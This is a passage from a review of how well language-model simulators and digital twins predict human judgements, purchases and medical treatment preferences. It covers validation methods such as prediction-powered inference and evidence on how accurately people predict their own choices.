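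But most models' judgments shifted most with the benefits, while people's shifted most with the relationship (12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for benefits). Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always shift in similar ways. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched only 35 percent of the verdicts but did better on two of the three kinds of shift, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61.

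These correlations come from just 20 scenarios and 132 people. If about a quarter of them saw each version of a scenario, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift, so even a perfect simulator would score badly.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about cause and effect led people and 46 open models to make similar mistakes, so insensitivity to wording is sometimes a human trait that a simulator should copy. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models' answers about whistleblowers with those of real people. The models broadly reproduced some of the human judgements but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did. A model that matches people's judgements but not the motives they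 infer may mispredict their judgements when a new scenario changes those motives.

### When a higher price means a different shop

Schröder's models responded too little to changes in meaning, but simulators can also change too much, altering things the researcher meant to hold constant. Gui and Toubia (2023) show this with shopping in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They varied the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the usual level and asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, whether it would buy. About 1,000 Americans answered similar questions.

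People bought less as prices rose, but simulated demand rose at first and then fell, even excluding the unusual case of a zero price.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in facts missing from the prompt. When the product's price was higher, it filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible because such things go together in real shops, but they put the simulated customer in a different situation at each price. A cheap carton of milk may be about to expire, for example, which would explain why the simulated customer didn't buy it.

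The prompt can be read as two different questions. One is what share of people buy when the price *happens to be* $8, written P(Y | D), where Y is the purchase and D the price. The other is what share buy when someone *sets* the price to $8 and changes nothing else, written P(Y | do(D)). The answers can be far apart, as a made-up example shows.

| | Cheap shop | Expensive shop |
|---|---|---|
| Share who buy at $4 | 60% | 90% |
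| Share who buy at $8 | 10% | 60% |

Suppose half of all customers are in a cheap shop and half are in an expensive one, whatever the price. Raising the price from $4 to $8 then cuts purchases from 75 to 35 percent. But if the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the cheap shop when the price is $4, and to the expensive shop when it is $8, it predicts a fall from 63 to 55 percent, or 8 points instead of 40.

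Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous if it stands for two questions with different correct answers. No model, however advanced, can get both right, because it receives the same text for both questions.

The same difficulty affects experiments of every kind. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a model by Perkowski that splits a simulator's error into a part that belongs to the person, a part that belongs to the condition, and noise. The personal part cancels when researchers compare the same simulated people in two conditions, which leaves

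average simulated effect = real average effect + (error in condition 1 − error in condition 0)

An imagined change of shop enters the last term directly. The simple version of this model also assumes that the treatment affects everyone equally, so it can justify an estimate of the average response but not of one person's.

### Remedies and their limits

Adding demographics to the prompt improved the simulated demand curves but didn't fix them. When Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its rival, though real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. Mentioning a fact gives it more weight in the model's answers, an effect that psychologists call focalism.

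This matters for digital twins, which depend on long descriptions. The Twin-2K-500 participants had taken the same pricing study, so Gui and Toubia could add facts to their descriptions in twelve steps, from 14 demographic variables to 30 variables that included personality and attitudes to money. As they added facts, the error first fell and then rose.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to tell the model that they draw the price at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. The new prompt reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. However, it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so the added information may not account for all of the improvement.

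Fine-tuning on real answers helped much more. Gui and Toubia tested each fine-tuned model on a group of products missing from its training data. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of buyers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| GPT-4o mini | Not told about the experiment | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned, same kind of prompt | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned with irrelevant Amazon purchases added, same kind of prompt | 0.233 | 0.120 |

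An error of 0.532 is worse than guessing 50 percent every time, which can never miss by more than 0.5. Explaining the experiment lowers the error to 0.397, which is still very poor. The good results required real people's answers to the same kind of question.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using past experiments by the media site Upworthy. Raw simulated answers recovered 39 percent of the real effect. Correcting them with a model learned from human data closed the gap, but only new human answers can show whether that correction still works for a new kind of treatment.

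None of this establishes what the nurse would think if she had never trained as a nurse. There was no random assignment to describe to the model, and some other facts about her should change. A simulator has to change her income, colleagues and working hours, which came from her career, but keep her parents and schooling, which came before it. Many facts, such as whom she married, could belong to either group. Two careful researchers could therefore write different prompts and get different answers, with no way to tell which was right.

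### Simulated what-if worlds

Companies already use simulators for such comparisons. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies for industry partners, all with invented people. Some of the studies create two versions of the same person that differ in one attribute, so both outcomes can be observed, whereas only one can be observed for a real person.

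In one study, 50 simulated drivers used an in-car assistant. Each driver had two versions, one that volunteered travel preferences and one that mentioned them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant satisfied the preferences of the version that volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which of three models played the driver. When the task was to add a breakfast stop for drivers avoiding tolls, it satisfied that version's preferences 4 points more often with GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 points more often with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 36 points less often with Claude Opus 5.

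The description of the person can reverse a simulation's result. With detailed personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's responses favored a contract with new payment and liability terms over one with only new liability terms by 17 points. Without personas, they favored the contract with only new liability terms by 16 points, although other differences between the prompts may have contributed.

Agreement was weaker for individuals than for groups. Two versions of GPT-5.6 played the same 1,000 fictional customers and said how much each would pay for services such as having someone inspect a used car. Both gave distrust of the person doing the job as the main obstacle for more than 90 percent of customers. But when choosing from ten prices and an option to refuse, they picked the same price for the same customer only 27 percent of the time. If the customers were real, at least one version would usually be wrong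 about what a customer would pay.

Some simulated effects are too uniform to be believable. In a study of workplace surveys, GPT-4.1 mini answered as each of 114 workers in both a supportive workplace and a strained one. All 114 simulated workers gave better answers in the supportive workplace, by an average of 3.85 points out of a possible 4 on a five-point scale. Real workers in the same workplace rarely agree that much.

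No real person took part in any of the twelve studies, and Zhu and colleagues present the results as ideas to test on people. The confidence intervals show how much the answers vary within the simulation, so a narrow interval does not mean that the answers are close to real behaviour.

Tests of how real individuals respond to a changed condition are rare. Pohl and colleagues come closest, because their participants rated their views before and after reading Reddit comments. If we assume that people would otherwise have repeated their first rating, the difference is the comments' effect on each person. The models predicted these changes poorly, and when they had to guess the first ratings, they gave too many people a neutral view. The same design would suit Schröder's deeds. People could rate the version with cats and the version with rats a few weeks apart, and a simulator would have to predict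 whose opinion changes.

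## Checking simulations when no human answer exists

Nobody can report what the nurse would think if she had never trained, so researchers can only check her simulator's answer indirectly. They have several substitutes for ground truth, but each depends on an assumption that may be false, and some can make a bad simulator look good.

### Extending results from answerable questions

The usual approach is to test a simulator on questions that people have answered, then trust it on related questions that they haven't. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it is useful for exploring ideas but can't support firm conclusions.

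A more careful version would order the answerable questions by their distance from the person's data, measure accuracy at each distance and extrapolate to the questions no human has answered. Suppose a simulator closes 50 percent of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and that of the person's own retest on held-out survey answers, 30 percent on new topics and 18 percent in new experiments. If each share is 60 percent of the one before, the next will be about 11 percent. If the decline is instead a straight line fitted to the same three points, the next will be about 1 percent. With ordinary sampling error, three points aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

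Both curves assume that the next step resembles the earlier ones. The best measures of distance require people's answers to the target question, so a counterfactual question's place on the ladder is unknown. Fidelity also varies widely within a step, as it did across the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' new experiments, so even the correct curve would be a poor guide to fidelity on any one question.

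Researchers can avoid extrapolating if they list every question they care about and ask people a random sample of them. The simulator's accuracy on the sample then estimates its accuracy on the whole list, with a known margin of error. Hullman and colleagues point out that this works even if the model has memorized some of the questions. Manning and Horton used this method with their invented games. But people have to be able to answer every question on the list, so the method doesn't work for questions about counterfactual pasts.

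A test can also miss a serious fault if it counts only successful replications. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee correct conclusions either. In another demonstration they cite, a model's yes-or-no labels were 90 percent accurate, but a regression using those labels was biased by roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to a variable in the analysis, for example if a simulator slightly overestimates one party's donations and underestimates the other's.

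### Recording a prediction and waiting

When a future event will answer a question, researchers can record the model, the prompt and the prediction beforehand, and score the prediction afterwards. The timing matters because of contamination, where the outcome of a past event may already be in the model's training data. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that many supposed predictions are about past events, and that removing identifying details from the prompt doesn't reliably help, since a model can often identify the event anyway.

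Waiting for an event gives answers only for the people it happens to. Suppose researchers record simulators' predictions of what 1,000 nurses would do if their hospitals closed, and 30 of the nurses lose their hospitals within two years. If the simulators are right about 21 of the 30, their accuracy is 70 percent, give or take about 16 points. To apply that figure to the other 970, we have to assume that nurses at failing hospitals are like nurses elsewhere, but many of the 30 probably saw the closure coming and had time to plan.

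Another problem with long forecasts is that the model will be obsolete before anyone can score it. With a ten-year forecast made in 2026, we would learn how good the simulator was only in 2036.

### Coherence and repeated runs

Researchers can also check a simulator without any human answers by asking it related questions and looking for contradictions. If the simulated nurse would strike over a 5 percent pay cut, she should also strike over a 10 percent cut. The assumption is that a simulator with a poor picture of someone will give inconsistent answers.

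Real people's answers don't always fit together, however. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) therefore compares a simulation's consistency with the human level and counts both too much and too little as errors. It does this for repeated questions and for questions reworded without changing their meaning. For the reworded questions, it also compares how often each original answer changes to each alternative. This is a better test than rewarding consistency, but it needs human data from similar questions.

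The more serious weakness of checking for coherence is that a stereotype can pass. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The simulated people's attitudes were much more tightly connected than real people's. Choosing the most coherent simulator could therefore mean choosing the one that exaggerates these connections most.

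Repeating a simulation has the same weakness. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of people, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), on their research centre's blog, summarises the results. The consistency score is the average rate at which results passed a test of agreement between waves.

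| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Diverse personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method reproduced its own results almost as reliably as the human surveys did. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. A company that checked its simulation only by running it again would have missed this problem. The simulated respondents were invented, so the study compares samples rather than individuals. But a digital twin of a real person can give the same wrong answer just as consistently.

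### Agreement among different models

Agreement between models from different companies would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent. The table shows what happens when two models each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly.

| Relation between the models' errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 9% | 42% | 84% |
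| Partly shared | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Identical | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

As the models share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Without human answers, we can't tell which row applies, because frequent agreement could also mean that both models are very accurate. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, since the models learn from much of the same text and companies train them in similar ways. Barrie and Cerina found one shared error, excess coherence, across their models.

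Disagreement is more informative, because when two models give different answers about the same person, at least one is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. The two versions of GPT-5.6 chose the same price for Zhu and colleagues' fictional customers only 27 percent of the time. If they agreed equally rarely about real customers, their average error rate would be at least 36 percent.

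### Asking the person

The person being simulated may be able to judge an answer she couldn't have supplied herself. The nurse could read her simulator's prediction of what she would believe if her life had gone differently, and accept or correct it.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, discuss this kind of self-recognition as one possible standard for a digital twin. Ideally, the person would judge that she could plausibly have said the simulator's outputs and would be willing to endorse them. They don't require the outputs to match exactly what she would have said, partly because that would usually be impossible to check. They argue that current systems fail even this looser standard.

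The same person can find many answers plausible. On a seven-point question about the strike, the nurse might accept a 4, a 5 or a 6, particularly if each comes with a sensible argument in her own style. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly reverse some of the answers people have just given, and many people then defend the reversed answers as their own. If people can miss a change to an opinion they stated minutes ago, they will probably accept some wrong answers to questions they have never considered. The simulator's argument could also persuade the nurse, so that she sincerely endorses a view she didn't hold before reading it.

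Researchers could help measure this by mixing the simulator's answers with decoys, which are answers written for another person of the same age, sex, education and party, without telling the nurse which are which. If she endorses 80 percent of her own simulator's answers and 72 percent of the decoys, only the 8-point difference is evidence that the simulator captures anything specific to her. Where she can, she should also write her own answer before she sees any others.

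Even with decoys, this test measures only what the nurse now believes about herself. Those beliefs may be good evidence of her present values, but they are weaker evidence of what she would think in a different life or conclude only after a year of reading.

### Correcting simulations with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human answers with many simulated ones. Unlike the other methods, it comes with a statistical guarantee. To estimate the average answer in a population, researchers ask *n* people, simulate the same *n* people, and simulate *N* more people from the same population. The estimate is

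θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ × [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) ]

Here Yᵢ is a person's real answer, f(Xᵢ) is the simulated answer for that person, and f(X̃ⱼ) is the simulated answer for someone in the larger group. Researchers choose λ, the weight given to the simulations, to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulations are useless, the best λ is close to 0, and the estimate is close to the ordinary average of the human answers.

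Suppose 100 nurses rate their support for a strike at 4.2 on average, while their simulators average 5.0. The simulators of 10,000 other nurses average 5.3, so the 100 nurses appear to happen to be 0.3 points less supportive than nurses in general. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.2 − (5.0 − 5.3), or 4.5. The simulated average for the first group is 0.8 points too high, but the same error affects both simulated averages and cancels out.

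That cancellation is why the human answers must come from the target setting. The method assumes that both groups come from the same population, or that researchers can reweight them to match, and that everyone answers the same question. Suppose researchers want to know how the nurses would answer after a hospital closure, and they apply the correction of −0.8 from nurses whose hospitals are open. If the simulators rate support 0.5 points too *low* after a closure, the corrected estimate will be 1.3 points too low, which is worse than no correction. Without human answers from the target setting, researchers can't calculate the formula's first term.

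Adding simulated responses to human data has so far improved precision only slightly. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. Applying the approach to two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as ground truth, increased the effective sample size by up to 14 percent.

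The guarantee also covers only the average. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that these corrections make the final estimate valid but don't make the individual simulated answers unbiased. Researchers could apply the formula to one person by sampling questions instead of people. If the nurse answered 50 questions drawn at random from a list of 1,000, researchers could correct the simulator's estimate of how strict her moral judgements are on average, but they still wouldn't know whether the simulator was right about any particular question she hadn't answered.

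### Patients who can no longer speak

Doctors already have to act on predictions they can't check. When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia and left no instructions, a relative usually has to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits it into the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide if able and the moral claim that doctors should follow the answer.

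Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain that researchers can't find out what treatment patients want once they are incapacitated. Most studies therefore use hypothetical scenarios. In one, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and the doctor asks whether to try to revive the patient if the heart stops. Patients who are still well enough to answer make a choice, and a relative of each patient separately tries to predict it.

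*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Their accuracy also fell as the scenario moved away from the patient's present life. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the review found that surrogates were right 79 percent of the time in scenarios involving the patient's current health and 58 percent of the time in those involving dementia.

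The 2007 paper compared surrogates with a simple rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. In scenarios where both could be scored, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, but spouses and children who had known the patient for decades still did no better than a rule that used no information about the patient's character or values.

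One reason may be that relatives fall back on their own preferences, much as simulators fall back on the model prior. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and predict their partners' decisions. Participants tended to predict that their partners would choose as they did. Discussions between patients and surrogates may mainly increase surrogates' confidence, since in earlier research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew*, they seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

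### Predicting treatment preferences with AI

If a crude rule can match relatives' accuracy, a better statistical model might exceed it. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it as using large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that even an accurate predictor would decide for patients according to what similar people want instead of the patients' own values.

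Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own data to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The proposal, known as the P4, drew more than a dozen published responses. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to them in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

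Some critics doubt that language models are accurate or stable enough, since irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness, can change the answer. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to wording and that only experiments can settle the matter. They also cite the accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview-based simulators and suggest that it would carry over to medicine. That is weak support, because demographics alone accounted for most of that normalized accuracy, and personal data barely helped in the economic games.

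Other critics, including Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, argue that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, and that a model can't do this. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that some preferences may not come from reasoning. This dispute is partly about ethics, so better predictions wouldn't end it.

The objection about validation is the hardest to answer. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity. A patient who recovers may have changed through the illness, so a later answer may differ from the one they would have given before. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that relatives' predictions are equally hard to check, and that doctors have to use some method. They therefore want to compare the methods on the same hypothetical scenarios. This is a good argument for using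 the predictor that does best on those scenarios, but it doesn't show how often that predictor would be right about patients who have lost capacity.

Researchers have begun to run such comparisons. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which Starke and Jox worked on, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer data about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Because this includes the demographic model, the result doesn't show that personal data is necessary. The models were also conventional machine-learning models, not simulators built from language models.

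Tests of language models give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 20 of a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments after seeing 28 others. It was right 70.5 percent of the time. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, and may have been more consistent than real people. The new questions were also similar to the examples, with the same format.

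*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a real person's answers about who should get a donated kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other answers. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82 percent of the time, so the examples contained enough information to predict individuals, but the language models didn't use it. Newer models may do better, but anyone building a P4 should check that it at least beats a simple method trained on the same data.

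All of these tests score predictions of what people *say* they would choose. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) stresses that this is often not what they do. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients also change their wishes unpredictably.

Earp and colleagues suggest a closer test using people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would give a predictor only earlier data, then compare its answers with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Earp and colleagues also mention other researchers' proposal that the P4 fill in an advance directive while the person can still approve or edit it, so that the doctor has the patient's own statement instead of an unconfirmed prediction. To reduce the risk that patients just accept plausible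 suggestions, the form could ask for their own answers first and show predictions only where they leave a question blank or their answers conflict.

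## How well people predict their own future and hypothetical choices

A nurse who fills in an advance directive is predicting what she will want in a condition she has never experienced. If her prediction is wrong, a simulator built from her answers won't necessarily repeat the error, because many errors in self-prediction are systematic and an outsider can sometimes correct them.

### Intentions and later behaviour

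*The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a review by Sheeran that pooled 422 studies. On average, people's intentions had a correlation of 0.53 with what they later did, accounting for 28 percent of the variance in behaviour. Intentions predicted behaviour better than attitudes or personality did. The simulators in Peng and colleagues' new experiments reached a correlation of only 0.197, but their task was harder, because studies of intentions ask people about the same behaviour that is later measured.

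Some of the 0.53 arises because people intend to do what they already do. A better test of new plans is to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour also changes. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 such experiments. According to McDermott's (2016) summary, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36.

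Most of the errors also come from people not doing what they said they would. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, a meta-analysis, puts the gap at 48 percent and finds that it comes from people who intend to exercise and then don't. A simulator should therefore discount "I will" much more than "I won't". If 48 of every 100 people who plan to exercise don't, the simulator should give a typical planner a 52 percent chance of exercising, even if she is certain she will.

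### Feelings, tastes and future selves

In a 1998 study of affective forecasting, or predicting one's own feelings, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that assistant professors expected to be much less happy in the first few years after a tenure decision if they were denied tenure than if they received it. But people who had been denied tenure within the past five years were about as happy as those who had received it. The forecasts and outcomes came from different people, so the study shows an average error but not which individuals misjudged their feelings.

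Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the wording of the questions exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. Someone who is asked how she will feel *in general* after an event may instead answer how she will feel *about the event*. Levine and colleagues found that forecasts were much more accurate when the question made clear which was meant. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error still appears in studies without this ambiguity. The dispute is about whether forecasts are too extreme on average, and even forecasts that are can correctly rank people by how upset they will be.

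The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) describe a related error, projection bias, with a formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

The parameter α ranges from 0, where a person predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she assumes they will be the same as her present ones. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who would receive it at a time of day when they were usually hungry, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 56 percent if they had recently eaten. Their hunger when choosing shouldn't have mattered, because both groups would be equally hungry when the snack arrived.

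Suppose the healthy nurse values a month on a breathing machine at 2 out of 10, but would value it at 8 if she were seriously ill. If α is 0.5, she will predict 5. A simulator that copies her forecast repeats the error, but one given α could calculate the right answer as (5 − 0.5 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8. To estimate α, researchers would need forecasts from other people who later became seriously ill, and the ratings those people gave once they were ill.

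Over longer periods, people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults in *The End of History Illusion*. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

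One objection is that people may remember more change than really happened. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a panel that had measured it twice, about a decade apart, and found about as much change as people remembered. Another is that predicting no change can be the best forecast. If the nurse's views are equally likely to move one point left or right, her best single guess is no change, even though they are certain to move. Comparing the sizes of predicted and actual changes would make this sensible guess look like an illusion. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who expects her tastes to move in an unknown direction should still pay less for a ticket to a band she likes now.

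### Moral choices with real consequences

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what people do in one. They brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. After 20 seconds, a very painful but nonlethal shock would go to the cage with five mice, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the cage with one. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

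Among students who only imagined the choice, 34 percent said they would not press, compared with 16 percent who didn't press when they faced it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least about 18 percent of people, give or take 11 points, would act differently from what they say. The share would be higher if some people also switched in the opposite direction. No student did both versions, so the study can't show who would switch.

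The study does provide some evidence about predicting individuals, because all the students had first judged ten hypothetical dilemmas, in most of which someone could harm one person to save several. Their judgements predicted the imagined choice about the mice but didn't significantly predict the real one. Converted to correlations, the relationships were about 0.21 and 0.08. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and moral identity didn't predict the real choice either. But students who approved of sacrificing one person to save several in the hypothetical dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

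Critics pointed out that the difference between those two correlations was not itself significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in their reply and acknowledged that the study had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. Another critic, Colman (2019), thought that hypothetical judgements probably do predict behaviour to some extent.

Later studies support Colman. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two volunteers receive a painful electric shock or give it to a third instead, and this time the shocks were real. According to the abstract, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. In an essay about the research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

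Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. Two thirds could still repeat their choice, because if 79 percent of people choose one option in each round and the two choices are unrelated, only about a third will switch. Many of those who switched did so deliberately, to spread the pain more fairly. A simulator told who had already received a shock, and how much the participant cared about fairness, might have predicted their switch.

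*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested predictions over a much longer interval. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. This time, they chose which of the other participants' $1 bonuses a trolley would destroy, knowing that some of the choices would be carried out. People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the hypothetical problems were more likely to do so with real money. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed by doing nothing.

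The same people's scores on "dark" traits such as psychopathy, and "light" ones such as faith in humanity, did not predict their choices in the way Dickinson had expected. This suggests that a person's answers to similar dilemmas, even old and hypothetical ones, are more useful to a simulator than a description of her character. But the stakes were small, and most participants chose the smaller loss every time, so a simulator could score well by predicting that choice for everyone.

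### Patients whose wishes change

The accuracy of an advance directive depends on whether the patient will still want the same treatment later. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients about their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answer at some point.

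That figure overstates how many patients changed their minds. Suppose every patient has a fixed view on a yes-or-no question but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, perhaps because of a bad day or a misreading. The share who appear to change at least once is then 18 percent with two assessments, 34 percent with four and 52 percent with seven. The average increase is about 7 percentage points per extra assessment, the same as Murali and colleagues found among the better studies. Errors like these could therefore produce the pattern on their own, but the match doesn't show that they did, because the 10 percent is invented.

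Some of the changes were probably real, though, because in several of the studies they were associated with patients' health, their emotional state or how well they understood their prognosis. In one study that Murali and colleagues mention but did not include, terminally ill patients were asked every 12 hours about their will to live, and it rose and fell with their condition. For simulating such patients, information about how they feel today may be more useful than another hour of interview about their values.

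Patients also seem to answer differently about their current condition than about conditions they imagine. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review covering people with several chronic illnesses, found that most would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their current health, but fewer would if they became terminally ill or dependent on others. This fits projection bias but doesn't prove it, because treatment may really be worth less to them in those conditions. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same patients again once they were in those conditions.

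### Why test-retest consistency is not a ceiling

Even when people change their answers often, their consistency is not a strict limit, because a simulator can avoid the noise in their second answers. A short calculation shows how much better it could do. Suppose each answer is the person's stable view plus random noise, with the noise independent and equally large on both occasions. The correlation between the two answers is then the share of the variance that comes from the stable view:

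r = variance of stable view ÷ (variance of stable view + variance of noise)

The correlation between a single answer and the predictions of a simulator that knew the stable view exactly would be

√r

If people's answers to the same questions asked twice correlate at 0.8, a perfect simulator's predictions would correlate with either set of answers at √0.8, or about 0.89. If people repeat 80 percent of their yes-or-no answers and every change is a random slip, each answer has about an 11 percent chance of being a slip, so a perfect simulator would match about 89 percent of them.

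The table applies this to the correlations from Park and colleagues' tests with Opus 5.5.

| Target | Retest correlation | Limit if the rest is noise (√r) | Simulator's correlation | Divided by retest | Divided by √r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 84% | 73% |
| Economic games | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 25% | 17% |

Dividing by the retest correlation overstates how close the simulator is to perfect, and the error grows as people's answers become less consistent. With a retest correlation of 0.44, a perfect simulator would score 150 percent.

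√r is the limit only under the assumptions above, and the real limit can be lower or higher. People may remember their first answers and repeat them. If the stable view accounts for 60 percent of the variance but memory raises the retest correlation to 0.8, a simulator that knows only the stable view can reach a correlation of √0.6, or 0.77, which is lower than the retest correlation. Some of what looks like noise may also be predictable. The participants who switched their choice to share out the shocks had a reason, and a patient's bad week may be in her medical record. A simulator with that information could exceed √r.

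Researchers can also raise the limit by asking people more than once and scoring the simulator against their average answer. With a retest correlation of 0.8, a perfect simulator's predictions would correlate at 0.94 with the average of two answers. Repeat surveys cost more, but they make it much easier to tell whether a low score comes from a mediocre simulator or a noisy question.

### When outsiders do better

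A simulation could also predict a person's behaviour more accurately than she does herself. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. About 83 percent said they would, and the students expected 56 percent of their peers to do the same. Only 43 percent bought one, which was much closer to their estimate for their peers. At most 60 percent of the students can therefore have predicted their own choice correctly, while a prediction that nobody would buy a flower would have been right for 57 percent.

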